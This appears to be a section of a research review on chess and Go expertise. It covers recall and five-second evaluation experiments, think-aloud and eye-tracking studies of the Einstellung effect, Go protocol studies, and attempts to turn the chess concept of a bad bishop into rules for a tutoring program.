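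Overlapping groups are a practical problem for a researcher who wants discrete concepts. Suppose two annotators are asked whether Black's group is thick. One considers only the wall, and the other includes a few loose stones trailing from it. They may give opposite answers even though they agree about the strength of every stone on the board. If annotators marked the stones they meant before answering, the researcher could distinguish this kind of disagreement from a real one about thickness.

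Concepts can overlap without being vague. One chess pawn can belong both to a pawn chain and to the king's shelter, and players have no difficulty with either term. Some of the chunks recalled by Chase and Simon's master also fell under more than one heading. Because of this overlap, a labelling scheme should record a separate answer for every concept, with the same stone or piece free to count towards several, instead of dividing the board into separate regions with one label each. Reitman studied only one master, so we don't know how common such overlap is among strong Go players.

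### Good moves in random positions

The main objection to all this work is that it may not be relevant to playing well. Holding and Reynolds (1982) gave players of different strengths random positions to recall, and the stronger players remembered no more than the weaker ones, as in Chase and Simon's experiment. But when they then asked the same players to choose a move in these positions, the stronger players chose better moves.

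The argument against the recognition theory starts from its claim that masters find good moves because they recognise familiar chunks, which bring moves to mind. Superior recall is the evidence that a master has recognised them. In the random positions, the stronger players recalled no more than the weaker ones, so they had presumably recognised no more chunks. If chunks were the source of their skill, their moves should have been no better. Their moves were better, so the skill must come at least partly from something else. Holding proposed search.

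Defenders of the theory answer that the recall test doesn't cover the positions a player imagines during a search, where recognition also operates. After a few sensible moves, a random position starts to look more like chess. A rook reaches an open file, or a king ends up sheltered behind pawns, and the stronger player can recognise patterns that were not there at the start. *Pattern Recognition Makes Search Possible*, a response to Holding's later writings, treats recognition and search as parts of one theory. It argues that Holding's theory, SEEK, which centres on search, lacks key mechanisms that recognition could supply. For example, a player who searches still has to decide which of perhaps 40 moves to look at first.

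Pooled studies have since shown that stronger players recall slightly more from random positions, so a second reply is that Holding and Reynolds may have missed a small difference in recognition. But recognizing one or two accidental groups of pieces seems unlikely to explain better moves, so search has to explain most of the difference in move quality.

That reply saves the theory from refutation but makes it harder to test, because a defender can attribute a good move in any position to recognition of a later position in the player's search, and no recall test has covered those later positions. Researchers could test it by stopping players during their search, showing them for five seconds a position they had just reached in their heads, and comparing recall across skill levels. If the recognition theorists are right, the stronger players' advantage should grow as the imagined positions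 become more natural.

Whoever is right in that dispute, players in Holding and Reynolds's study who did equally well on the memory test still differed in the quality of their decisions about the same positions. Researchers choosing people to label positions should therefore not use recall to test their judgment, especially for unusual positions.

### From chunks to named concepts

The recall experiments are strong evidence that experienced players encode meaningful configurations within seconds, and that they do so through knowledge of chess or Go rather than better general memory. A master could therefore plausibly judge a bishop in five seconds, since the relevant pawns are among the things masters take in fastest. Over half of the chunks that Chase and Simon's master recalled contained a pawn chain.

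A chunk that contains a pawn chain need not encode the concept of a bad bishop. The master might store the pawns as a familiar shape and judge the bishop afterwards, in a separate step that does not affect the order or timing of his recall. He might also group the bishop with its pawns only because they are adjacent and the same colour, as a non-player would. To show that a group corresponded to the concept, an experimenter would need to find that it appeared with bad bishops in many formations and disappeared when a small change freed the bishop.

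Linhares and Brum (2007) looked for abstract categories more directly by asking players to match positions that were alike. Stronger players were better at matching positions by abstract relations when the pieces stood on different squares. Bilalić and Gobet objected that the players had done so because the instructions told them to. Linhares and Brum replied that the novices couldn't do it even with the instructions. Gong and colleagues, who recount the exchange, cite Neil Charness's suggestion that skilled players have several kinds of representation and use whichever suits the task. If so, the objection matters for theories of perception but much less for labelling, because strong players who annotate positions also work under instructions and only need to be able to apply a category when asked.

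Accurate recall also does not make a judgment correct. Two masters can both rebuild a position perfectly and still disagree about who stands better. The recall task measures only how accurately they remember where the pieces stood.

Gong and colleagues suggest reversing the order of the task, as de Groot did in his original studies, by asking players to choose a move first and testing their memory of the position afterwards. The same order could work for studying concepts. An experimenter could ask players whether a bishop is bad, then remove the board without warning and ask them to rebuild it. If players who had just judged the bishop remembered its pawns unusually well, and misplaced pawns when they had misjudged it, that would be evidence of which pieces the judgment depended on. The experimenter would still need to check separately whether the judgment was right.

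## Experiments in which players evaluate positions

Recall tests don't measure whether a quick judgment is correct. To find out, Dennis Holding (1979) and Neil Charness (1981) asked players who stood better. Holding allowed three minutes per position, while Charness used endgames and allowed ten seconds. Both found that better players gave better evaluations. However, as Chassy and colleagues point out, the strongest participants in both experiments were Class A players, rated between 1800 and 2000, so neither tested experts. Holding's players also had time to calculate a good deal, so his results don't isolate quick judgment.

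### Five seconds with world-class players

Chassy and colleagues tested 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world. Eight were rated above 2700, including one above 2800.

The 56 positions came from recent games between professionals rated about 2600. Chassy and colleagues avoided games by the very top players because annotators publish evaluations of those games, which the participants might have remembered. They also left out positions with a king in check or in danger of checkmate. For each of the seven steps on the players' scale, they chose eight positions, four with about 16 pieces and four with about 25.

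Each position appeared on a screen for five seconds. Then seven possible answers replaced the board, and the player picked one. Chassy and colleagues numbered the answers from −3 to 3 and measured the error as the distance between the player's answer and the evaluation of the engine Fritz 12. If Fritz gave White a clear advantage (2) and the player thought Black had a small one (−1), the error was 3.

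| Group | Players | Average rating | Average error (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate masters | 14 | 2106 | 1.58 |
| Masters | 15 | 2314 | 1.52 |
| International players | 17 | 2486 | 1.39 |
| World-class players | 17 | 2691 | 1.17 |

Rating explained 44% of the variation in error between players. In Chassy and colleagues' linear fit, the average error fell by about 0.07 steps for every extra 100 rating points. Stronger players were more accurate without taking longer to answer.

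The 44% is partly due to the wide range of ratings, from about 2000 to over 2800. Among players within 200 points of each other, rating would probably explain much less. The result is still strong evidence that quick evaluation improves with playing strength well beyond the level of the strongest players Holding and Charness tested.

### Comparison with guessing

An error of 1.17 steps is hard to judge without knowing what someone could score by guessing. Chassy and colleagues give no such baseline, but one can be calculated from their design, which had eight positions at each of seven steps. A person who answered "equal" every time would be wrong by three steps on the decisive positions, two on the clear advantages, one on the small advantages and none on the equal positions. The average error would be (3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2 + 3) / 7 = 12/7, or about 1.71. Someone who picked answers at random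 would average 16/7, or about 2.29.

All four groups did much better than random answers, but the comparison with "equal" is less flattering. The candidate masters' error was only 8% below 1.71 and the masters' 11% below. For the international players the figure was 19%, and for the world-class players 32%. (These percentages, like the baselines, are not in the paper.)

If the fitted line continued below the ratings in the sample, it would reach an error of 1.71 at a rating of about 1990. A strong club player with five seconds might therefore do no better than someone who never saw the position. This is an extrapolation, though a much shorter one than Chassy and colleagues make. They calculate that the line reaches zero error at a rating of 4366, about 1,500 points above the world's best player at the time.

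A player whose average error is 1.71 may still know something about the positions. For example, a player might correctly name the stronger side in 70% of the unequal positions and always call the advantage "clear". These answers are off by at most one step when the side is right, by three to five steps when it is wrong, and by two steps when the position is equal. The average error is exactly 12/7, the same as for someone who always answers "equal", although this player identifies the stronger side far more often than chance.

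Caution can have the opposite effect. A player who always knew which side stood better but never claimed more than a small advantage would average 6/7, or about 0.86, far better than the world-class group.

The average error therefore depends on both what a player knows about the position and how the player uses the scale. Some of the difference between the groups could come from how they use the scale, for example if stronger players have had more practice at matching these seven terms to positions. Counting how often each group named the correct side would help separate the two, but Chassy and colleagues report only the distances.

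### Errors at the extremes

Errors were larger when one side had a large advantage than when the position was nearly even. Chassy and colleagues suggest that players have little reason to study such positions in depth, because they are uncommon and a player who reaches a lost one can resign. They add that the result might come from having so few positions at each level of advantage.

The scale itself provides another explanation. Someone who knew no chess would produce the same pattern, as these calculated errors show:

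| Engine's evaluation | Always "equal" | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 1.71 |
| Small advantage | 1 | 1.86 |
| Clear advantage | 2 | 2.29 |
| Decisive advantage | 3 | 3.00 |

Random answers do worse at the ends of the scale because an answer can miss a decisive advantage by six steps but equality by only three. A lean towards "equal" makes this pattern much stronger. Such a lean would be sensible for a player who isn't sure, because most positions in games between evenly matched players are not decisively won or lost. But two positions in seven were decisive in this experiment, so the same habit would have lost points.

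The list of answers may also have encouraged players to choose "equal". Chassy and colleagues' scale omits two symbols that chess writers often use, one for an unclear position and one for positional compensation for lost material. *Evaluation Function Tuning via Ordinal Correlation*, a paper on adjusting chess programs to match human assessments, excludes positions marked with either symbol because writers use them inconsistently. Without an "unclear" option, players who could not tell after five seconds who stood better had no way to report this, and "equal" was the obvious substitute.

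Even with these possibilities, lack of study could still be the explanation. If players named the correct side in decisive positions but chose too mild a term, they were probably being cautious. If they often named the wrong side, they were misjudging the positions. The absolute distances don't distinguish between these two cases.

### Crowded positions

The players' average error was 1.31 steps on positions with about 16 pieces and 1.50 on those with about 25. Both sets had four positions at each step, so always answering "equal" would give an average error of 1.71 on either set. The players did better than that by 0.40 steps on the less crowded positions but only 0.21 on the crowded ones, about half as much.

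Chassy and colleagues take this difference as evidence for template theory and against the Dreyfus account, though experts may also have seen fewer close matches to crowded positions.

Another problem with the comparison is that the old engine used as the reference may well be less accurate when the board is crowded and there are more moves to examine. The measured distance would then grow even if the players judged both kinds of position equally well. The two sets may also have differed in how visible the advantage was. With 16 pieces left, a decisive advantage may be an extra piece that a master notices immediately, whereas with 25 it may depend on a sequence of moves that nobody could find in five seconds. Chassy and colleagues published the 56 positions, so a current engine could evaluate them again to check the old engine's accuracy.

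### Limits of the five-second test

Chassy and colleagues limited players to five seconds because they wanted to measure intuition. The players' errors are therefore not an estimate of how accurate masters are in normal analysis, when an annotator can take as long as necessary.

Players also had somewhat longer than five seconds, because they could keep thinking after the board disappeared. On average, they took about two and a half seconds more to answer. A master can remember most of a position after a brief look, so some may have followed a line or two in their heads. The extra time probably doesn't explain the effect of skill, since stronger players also made smaller errors when they answered in less than a second.

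Chassy and colleagues also had to convert Fritz's numerical evaluations into seven terms, and they do not explain where they drew the boundaries. Two positions with nearly identical numbers could fall on opposite sides of a boundary, and a player who gave both the same answer would be a full step off on one of them. Fritz 12 is also much weaker than current engines, so some of the measured errors may be Fritz's rather than the players'.

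Players' distance from an engine's evaluations also doesn't show how much they agree with each other. Two players who are each wrong by one step on every position agree perfectly if they always err in the same direction, but differ by two steps if one always errs towards White and the other towards Black. The world-class players' average error of 1.17 is compatible with either case, so the experiment measures validity against Fritz but not reliability.

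These players judged whole positions, not individual features such as a bad bishop, so the error figures can't be used as error rates for strategic concepts.

### Extra thinking time

None of these experiments had the same players evaluate a position at a glance and again after analysis. The closest evidence comes from experiments on choosing moves. In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts’ superior tactical decision-making* (2012), Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues gave players tactical positions with a clear best move. They used a chess program to compare the first move each player mentioned with the move that player finally chose. Experts and weaker players both improved significantly with extra thought, on easy and difficult problems.

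*Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) describes that experiment in more detail. The players had five minutes per position and thought aloud. The stronger group had an average rating of 2194, and the weaker group 1836. The stronger players chose the first move they had mentioned more often than the weaker players did on easy positions (73% against 50%), but not on difficult ones (22% against 25%).

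The first move a player mentions may already reflect some thought. Chassy and colleagues note that players usually spend a couple of minutes getting their bearings before they examine moves. Moxley and colleagues compared the first move mentioned with the final choice, so they may have underestimated the benefit of thinking. The quality of the first move explained 7.8% of the variation in the players' skill, and the quality of the final move explained 15.2%. Both figures are well below the 44% for five-second evaluations. Chassy and colleagues suggest that evaluating positions measures intuition better than choosing moves does, but they also used more positions, which makes each player's score more dependable, and had a much wider range of strong players.

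Elite players also play better with more time. Vidulich and Tsang compared the games of 20 grandmasters (average rating 2671) in slow and fast tournaments held at the same event. The slow games allowed about three minutes per move and the fast ones 7.5 seconds. They used an engine to measure how much worse each move was than the best one available. The average loss was 0.20 pawns per move in the slow games and 0.38 in the fast ones, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in the fast games. The comparison is unusually clean because the same people played the same opponents at both speeds.

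All of this evidence concerns moves, and a player can choose a bad move for reasons that have little to do with positional judgment. A grandmaster who overlooks a fork in a fast game may still have evaluated the position well. To learn more about positional judgment, researchers have to separate strategic positions from tactical ones.

### Strategic and tactical positions

Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, tested 34 chess players, most of them competitors at a European university championship. Two grandmasters chose two positions with a tactical solution and two that called for a long-term plan. For each position, the players had 15 seconds to write down the best move and another 45 seconds to list other candidates. They then had four more minutes to calculate before making a final choice, and could keep their original move. The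 grandmasters scored the moves from 1 (a blunder that loses) to 5 (the best move), taking Stockfish 12's evaluations into account.

Players rated 2400 or more averaged 3.75, those rated 2000 to 2399 averaged 3.26, and those below 2000 averaged 2.60. The groups differed significantly only in the tactical positions, which were also the only ones where extra time significantly improved moves. Medvegy and colleagues had expected the strongest players' advantage to be largest in the strategic positions, because strategic planning draws heavily on recognised patterns.

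Medvegy and colleagues suggest that strategic positions give players fewer chances to make a large mistake. This explanation is simpler than the idea that strategic judgment is nearly complete after 15 seconds and varies little with strength, which would conflict with the clear effect of rating on five-second evaluations. Engine scores for one of the strategic positions support their explanation. In a later experiment, the moves players chose there scored between 0.5 and −0.9, whereas those in one of the tactical positions scored between 1.6 and −9.9. If nearly every sensible move keeps the game balanced, a player who misunderstands the position can still choose an acceptable one. Move quality is then a poor measure of strategic understanding, and asking players to evaluate the position is probably a better one.

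The strongest group's fast moves were as good as their slow ones, which Medvegy and colleagues take as a sign that masters can trust their intuition. The evidence for this is thin, because the group had only ten players, the study used only four positions, and the test of whether the benefit of time depended on strength fell just short of statistical significance. Medvegy and colleagues concede that one of the two strategic positions was not clearly strategic, since its second-best move was a tactical idea. The fast and slow games of the 20 grandmasters are much better evidence about the value of time, at least for play as a whole.

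Raab, Klenk and colleagues repeated the experiment online in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (2026), using the same four positions and 92 players, most of them weaker than the original participants. Three members of the original team took part. On the grandmasters' scoring, the average move improved from 2.22 under time pressure to 3.11 without it in the tactical positions, and from 2.41 to 2.75 in the strategic ones. This resembles the original finding that time matters more in tactics, but Raab and colleagues found no significant effects when they analysed these gains.

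The two experiments differed on whether the first move a player thinks of is better than later ones. In the original, the strongest players' first candidate move was better than their second and third, but players rated below 2400 showed no reliable advantage for their first move. In the replication, the first four moves players listed did not differ significantly in quality. A master's first impression may therefore be worth more than a strong club player's.

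The method of scoring also affected the results. Without time pressure, moves in the tactical positions got higher scores on average from the grandmasters (3.11 against 2.75), but moves in the strategic positions got better evaluations from Stockfish (−0.14 against −1.05). This is partly because bad moves do more damage in tactical positions, which lowers the engine's average but has less effect on a five-point scale. Some individual scores also conflict. In the first tactical position, the grandmasters gave one rook move 3 out of 5, a score meant for moves that hold the balance, while Stockfish put White at −2.9 after it, a large disadvantage. The grandmasters did not judge at a glance, and they could consult engine evaluations. Raab and colleagues accept that the best move depends on the standard used.

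### Experiments with Go players

There seems to be no comparable experiment in which Go players evaluate positions under a time limit. A search of PubMed, a database of biomedical research, found none, but it could easily have missed work published only in Japanese, Chinese or Korean.

The nearest parallel is from shogi, or Japanese chess. *Quick concurrent responses to global and local cognitive information underlie intuitive understanding* describes a study of 12 professionals, 12 amateurs and 12 people who didn't play. The researchers concluded that experts respond quickly both to the position as a whole and to its parts. But shogi players, like chess players, try to trap a king with pieces that move in different ways, so the result may not apply to judgments about walls and territory in Go.

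A Go experiment could avoid some of the difficulties with the chess scale. A game of Go ends with a score, so an experimenter could ask players to estimate the final margin in points instead of choosing between a "small" and a "clear" advantage. The experimenter would still need to compare the players' estimates with guessing, because if most of the positions came from close games, a player who always answered "about even" would again look like a fairly good judge.

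## What players say they are doing and what they do

The timed experiments show how accurate players' judgments were, but not how the players reached them. The obvious way to find out is to ask them, though psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust the answers.

### Thinking aloud and giving reasons

In a think-aloud experiment, participants say whatever is going through their minds while they work on a problem. The experimenter records them and doesn't ask for explanations. De Groot's work on chess relied on transcripts of this kind, which psychologists call protocols.

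Many psychologists dismissed the think-aloud method as a form of introspection, which had a poor scientific reputation. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended it in the 1980s. They argued that what people report during a task is largely trustworthy, because what they are attending to is in short-term memory, and saying it aloud may slow their thinking but otherwise changes it little. They were warier of questions asked afterwards, especially about people's reasons, because people who no longer remember what they were thinking may guess.

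Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one of their experiments, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people usually explain their behaviour using general beliefs about what causes such behaviour. Those beliefs are often right, so the explanation may be right too, but an onlooker could have given the same one.

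These two views mostly concern different kinds of report. A player who says "now I'm looking at the knight check" is reporting what is on their mind, whereas "I chose it because his king was weak" is a claim about what caused the choice. Simon could therefore defend verbal reports and still hold that masters can't explain their intuitions. If players are aware only of the result of recognition, a master who recognises a bad bishop at a glance might say only "bad bishop". A protocol of such a quick positional judgment could be trustworthy and still contain almost no information.

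Suppose an annotator marks a bishop as bad and then types, "the pawns on d5 and e6 block it." The annotator is explaining a decision already made, so the typed reason resembles the reports that Nisbett and Wilson distrusted, even if the pawns do block the bishop. A recording of annotators thinking aloud before they answered would be better evidence of which pieces they considered, though players can still be wrong about what they are attending to.

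### Players who kept looking at their first idea

Psychologists use the German word *Einstellung*, roughly "mental set", for the way a familiar idea can stop people from finding a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in 1942 using puzzles about measuring water with jugs. *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that Luchins's participants solved five puzzles by the same method. More than 80% then missed a shorter method in the next two puzzles, and 64% failed a puzzle that only the shorter method could solve. Only 5% of people who had skipped the first five puzzles failed that one.

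Saariluoma found something similar in chess. He gave 12 players several problems that they could solve by smothered mate, in which a knight checks a king whose own pieces block its escape. Smothered mate also worked in the next position, but there were two quicker wins, and ten of the players missed both. After practising one of the quicker wins, the players found it when they saw the position again, but they still missed the other.

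Bilalić and colleagues relied on what experienced players already knew instead of using the warm-up problems. They asked players to think aloud while looking for White's quickest win in a position with two forced checkmates. One was a smothered mate in five moves, a pattern that all good players know. The other was less familiar but took only three moves: White's queen gives check on e6, moves to h6, and then mates on h7 or g7.

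All the players soon found the smothered mate and said they were looking for something shorter. Those who failed to find it then saw a control position, identical except that Black's bishop stood on h5 instead of c6. From h5 the bishop guards f7, where White's knight has to land, so the smothered mate no longer works but the three-move mate still does. Weaker players saw only the control position. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, give the percentage of players who found the three-move mate:

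| Players | Both mates possible | Only the three-move mate possible |
|---|---|---|
| International masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | – | 63% |
| Class B | – | 13% |
| Class C | – | 0% |

Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the familiar mate reduced the experts' performance to that of players about 600 rating points weaker. This estimate is rough. Some groups were probably small, since 63% and 13% correspond to five and one players out of eight. The candidate masters also matched the Class C players only because both groups scored 0%, the lowest possible score.

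The effect is much clearer than its size. Every candidate master missed the other mate when the smothered mate was also possible, and found it once the smothered mate was gone. Practice on the earlier position doesn't explain their success, because comparable experts who saw only the control position solved it in 37 seconds, while those who had worked on the earlier position first needed 78.

To find out why the experts failed, Bilalić and colleagues recorded the eye movements of two new groups of candidate masters. One group saw the position with both mates and the other saw the control position. For each player, they measured the percentage of time spent looking at the squares that matter only for the smothered mate (f7, g8 and g5) and at those that matter only for the three-move mate (b2, h6, h7 and g7). They analysed the first ten seconds and the last five separately, and divided the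 time in between into four equal parts.

When both mates were possible, nobody found the shorter one. The players all said they had looked for it after spotting the smothered mate, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares involved in the smothered mate. In the control position, everyone found the three-move mate. These players looked about equally at relevant and irrelevant squares at first, then concentrated on the key squares shortly before announcing the solution. Bilalić and colleagues plot the percentages as curves without giving the figures or the number of players, so readers can see the direction of the difference but can't judge its size precisely.

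The players who said they were looking for a shorter mate probably did intend to look for one, but they were wrong about what they were actually doing. For the same reason, when an annotator says "I considered the whole position", that is good evidence that they meant to, but weaker evidence that they did. Asking players to name each move as it occurred to them might have revealed the problem, because the same moves would have kept coming up.

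The eye data also have a weakness, because the two sets of squares are very close together. A player looking at g8, which is next to both g7 and h7, might have been considering a queen capture on g7. This is less of a worry because the control group's eyes did move to the key squares before they gave the answer. Still, a position with the two ideas on different parts of the board would be better.

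### Good first ideas and bad ones

In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested 17 experts, with an average Canadian rating of 2223, and 17 novices, who were active club players without a rating. The players had up to three minutes to choose White's best move in each of 12 positions, eight of which were included to disguise the experiment's purpose.

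In the other four positions, one corner of the board seemed to offer a well-known checkmate, but a black piece prevented it. The best move was always elsewhere. In one position the familiar move, a bishop check, was still good for White, but in the other three the familiar moves were blunders.

Eight of the 17 experts and 8 of the 17 novices chose the bishop check, a good move but not the best one. When the familiar move was a blunder, all the experts and most of the novices avoided it. Eye movements matched these choices. Players who chose the bishop check kept looking at that corner throughout, while the nine experts who found the best move gradually looked away. In the positions with blunders, both experts and novices gradually looked away.

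Sheridan and Reingold suggest that a blunder gives players feedback. When players discover that the familiar move loses material, they have a reason to look for another, but they have no such reason when the familiar move improves White's position. This is plausible, but only one of the four positions had a good familiar move, so something peculiar to that position might have contributed to the result.

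Sheridan and Reingold also asked the players afterwards what they had thought about the corner. Their answers agreed fairly well with the eye movements. The nine experts who found the best move said they had ruled out checkmate and then looked elsewhere. Of the eight who chose the bishop check, two had not ruled out checkmate, and the other six thought the move improved White's position. People can therefore give a reasonable account of the order of their ideas afterwards, though the interview pictures had the corner marked, which may have prompted some answers.

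The interviews also show why time spent looking at a square is an imperfect measure of being stuck. One expert had wanted to bring an idle knight towards the corner, and so had a good reason to look back there. Experts who found the best move looked at the corner more often than those who chose the bishop check, but more briefly each time. Sheridan and Reingold therefore recommend counting separate visits as well as measuring total time, the measure Bilalić and colleagues had relied on.

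All these positions were tactical, so applying the results to positional judgment requires a further inference. If the feedback explanation is right, positional judgments should be more vulnerable than tactical ones, because a player who wrongly expects checkmate can find the defence by calculating another move, but no single reply refutes the claim that a bishop is bad. A roughly correct first impression would then be especially hard to improve on.

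Sheridan and Reingold mention a possible parallel in radiology, where finding one abnormality can keep an expert from finding others, though researchers dispute the cause. Annotators who list whatever features they notice may similarly stop after the most obvious one. If so, when a master doesn't list "bad bishop", that would be poor evidence that the bishop is good. Asking about each concept directly, in an order that varies between annotators, should reduce the problem.

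### Textbook principles and players' moves

Players also state general principles, such as "develop your pieces before moving the queen". Chess textbooks are full of them, so researchers can compare them with moves from thousands of games without interviewing anyone. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for openings.

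They wrote a program that tracks 16 features of a game. Five count how often a player has moved each kind of piece other than the king. Eight represent basic guidelines, including controlling the centre, castling, and caution with early queen moves. The last three concern defending, attacking and pinning, and trading pieces. The program records the features before and after each move, and does the same for moves the player could have made but didn't. A simple statistical model then uses only these records, without the full board position, to predict whether the player chose a given move.

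Skidanov and colleagues used 5,000 games from the website Lichess between players rated 1200 to 1600, in which each player had 10 to 20 minutes. They took the moves up to the point where both sides had castled, or the first ten moves by each side if they never did. Their models classified about 80% to 84% of the moves correctly. For comparison, they retrained Maia, a neural network designed to predict human moves, on openings alone and report that it scored 47% to 53%. The three more advanced features raised the most accurate model's score by only one or two percentage points and slightly lowered the scores of some others.

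The comparison with Maia is hard to interpret because Skidanov and colleagues don't explain how they converted Maia's predictions into yes-or-no answers. They used equal numbers of played and unplayed moves, so random guessing would score about 50%, and it would be strange for a network trained to predict human moves to do no better. Maia's developers instead test whether it predicts the exact move a player chose out of perhaps 30 legal ones, and 50% is a good score on that test. The two scores may therefore not measure the same thing.

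A model that is right about 82% of the time can still fail to single out the move a player chose. If there are 30 legal moves and the model wrongly accepts 18% of the 29 that the player rejected, it will accept about five of them, usually along with the move actually played. Skidanov and colleagues also tried to predict how likely players were to choose each move, which is closer to choosing among alternatives, but could not match Maia.

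Even so, the high scores suggest that textbook principles help predict how these players move, though they don't show that players consult the principles. Someone who has memorised the first eight moves of an opening will castle early and develop the knights because they learned those moves. The features would predict these moves even if the player had never heard of the principles, and memorised moves are most common in the opening.

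Skidanov and colleagues chose players rated 1200 to 1600 because they expected such players to go "by the book". The Dreyfus brothers would agree that less advanced players follow rules, so success with this group is weak evidence about masters.

A better test would be to ask players which principles they follow and then check whether those principles predict their moves better than ones they don't mention. The positions should be unfamiliar, to reduce the influence of memory, and different principles should favour different moves in them. If a player's stated principles predicted no better than the others, the player would probably be repeating textbook advice.

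### Words and skill in Go

In the 1990s, researchers looked more closely at Go players' own words. For *A Protocol Study of Problem Solving in the Game of Go* (1996), Saito and Yoshikawa recorded twelve games in which the opponents sat in separate rooms and played each other by computer, so each could talk freely without the other hearing.

The players considered an average of only 1.5 candidate moves between one move and the next. In about 80% of these intervals they evaluated moves without looking ahead. When they did look ahead, they usually followed a single line with few branches, four moves deep on average and never more than 11. They judged the position at the end of the line sometimes by its pattern, such as whether the stones had good shape, and sometimes by reasoning in words about what each side was trying to do.

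These figures come from what the players said. Players may not mention moves they reject instantly or replies they find obvious, so the true number of candidates could be higher than 1.5, and the share of decisions made without looking ahead could be lower than 80%.

Saito and Yoshikawa concluded that language is as important as pattern knowledge in Go, mainly because it reduces the number of moves a player has to consider. For example, a player who thinks "I should attack from my thick wall" can ignore most of the board. *Various Aspects of Verbal Protocol of Game of Go* (2000), a later report on a large collection of recorded verbal protocols, offers a related hypothesis, that players look ahead to check whether a plan will work. If this is right, Go players use words to choose moves as well as to describe their choices afterwards.

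Saito and Yoshikawa also observed that stronger players seemed to talk more and in more depth, which doesn't fit the idea that players lose the ability to explain themselves as they improve. Yoshikawa, Kojima and Saito (1999) ran three experiments on this, reported in *Relations between skill and the use of terms*. They counted the Go terms that players used spontaneously and classified them, for instance as strategic or tactical. They also tested how well the players knew the configurations of stones. Even players who knew many terms used them differently depending on their skill.

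The third experiment used a form of Go in which two players on the same team discuss their moves. Yoshikawa and colleagues also analysed published reports of similar games between professionals. Experts often used Go terms and understood their partners without a full explanation. Intermediate players also used many terms, but often discussed their own and their opponents' plans.

To explain the results, Yoshikawa and colleagues proposed, as a hypothesis, an "iceberg model" of how the brain represents a Go term. The name suggests that the spoken word is the visible part of a larger body of knowledge.

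An expert's remark may therefore be short because the listener needs no explanation. "That's thick" can be enough for a partner of similar strength who is looking at the same board and knows the plan. A researcher who has only the word "thick" lacks that shared knowledge. The intermediate players' longer discussions would be easier for the researcher to follow, but those players understand the position less well.

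Players may also use the same word to mean different things. Kojima and Yoshikawa (1999) write in *知識と用語の相互獲得モデルとその詰碁への適用*, a paper on how learners acquire knowledge and terms together, that players of different skill differ in how many Go terms they can explain and in the meaning they give them. A researcher who combines labels from beginners and experts could therefore be treating two concepts as one.

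Kojima and Yoshikawa also wrote a program to show how a player might learn patterns before the words for them. The program extracted 3,636 rules from 1,038 problems about capturing or saving groups of stones. Each rule linked a small pattern of stones to a move. The program used these rules to solve new problems about as well as a 2 kyu human player. It then found 412 arrangements that recurred across many rules and treated them as terms. These included the *hane*, a common move that bends around an enemy stone.

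The program shows that useful knowledge can exist before there is a word for it, at least in a machine. But a hane depends on two or three neighbouring stones, while a group's thickness may depend on half the board, so the program's success with local moves is little evidence that anyone could extract a definition of thickness in the same way.

### From attention to concepts

Researchers have directly measured how strong chess players' reports of their attention differ from their behaviour, at least in tactical positions. The best evidence on how well people can report the causes of their choices comes from ordinary people making everyday decisions, such as choosing stockings. Chess masters might know their own reasons better because they spend years analysing their games, but they might also be more prone to false explanations because they can easily find a respectable chess reason for almost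 any judgment.

None of these experiments measures how far a player's description of a positional concept differs from the concept the player uses. Experts have struggled to define the bad bishop, which suggests a difference, but a poor definition could also mean that the concept has no sharp boundary or that definitions are hard to write.

A chess version of the stocking experiment could at least test whether masters know what influences their use of a concept. Researchers could show two comparable groups of masters the same positions, and tell one group that Black won and the other that Black lost. If masters called Black's bishop bad more often when they believed Black had lost, but still gave the pawns as their only reason, their explanations would have left out the influence of the result they were told.

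## Turning a chess concept into rules: the bad bishop

Masters find the bad bishop hard to define, but they can usually say why a particular bishop is bad. Možina and colleagues went through positions with two experts and built a definition from their explanations. They needed rules for recognising bad bishops so that the chess tutoring program they were developing could comment on them.

Two of the study's five authors served as the experts: Jana Krivec, a woman grandmaster, and Matej Guid, a FIDE master. Both titles normally require a rating of at least 2300. Krivec and Guid judged Black's only bishop in each of 200 middlegame positions from real games and called 78 of the bishops bad.

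### Rules written by hand

In his doctoral thesis, *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, Guid (2010) describes how he and Krivec first tried to write the rules themselves, using only the features that the engine Crafty calculates to evaluate a position. Under their three rules, a bishop was bad if many of its own side's pawns stood on its colour and it attacked few squares, with limits that depended on how many pawns Black had. The rules agreed with the experts' judgments in only 59% of 200 positions. In Guid's version of the data, 80 of the bishops were bad, so always answering "not bad" would have scored 60%.

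This is weaker evidence than it first seems that experts can recognise a concept without being able to define it, because Crafty's features suited the concept badly. Guid gives the example of a black bishop on c8, stuck behind pawns on e6 and d5. If those pawns stood on g6 and h7 instead, the bishop would no longer be bad, but Crafty would apply the same penalty because it counted every pawn on the bishop's colour equally. If a black rook also moved to d7, Crafty would rate the bishop as worse than in the original position, because the bishop would attack one square fewer.

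The choice of positions also counted against the rules. Guid and his colleagues used the rules to pick positions from a large database, and deliberately included many bishops that the rules classified as bad, because they expected the experts to disagree with many of these classifications. The sample therefore contains unusually many false positives, and the same rules might have done much better on ordinary positions.

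Programmers have written other versions of the concept for engines. Chess Programming Wiki's *Bad Bishop* suggests a table listing, for each of the 64 squares, the pawn positions that would make a bishop there bad. According to the same page, Crafty treats a bishop as bad only if its forward mobility is impaired. This doesn't match Guid's description, though the two may refer to different versions of the program.

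A crude rule does less harm in an engine than in a tutor, because the engine also looks ahead and a small error in one term of its evaluation often won't change its choice of move. A tutor that calls a good bishop bad teaches the student something false, so Guid considered a wrong comment worse than no comment.

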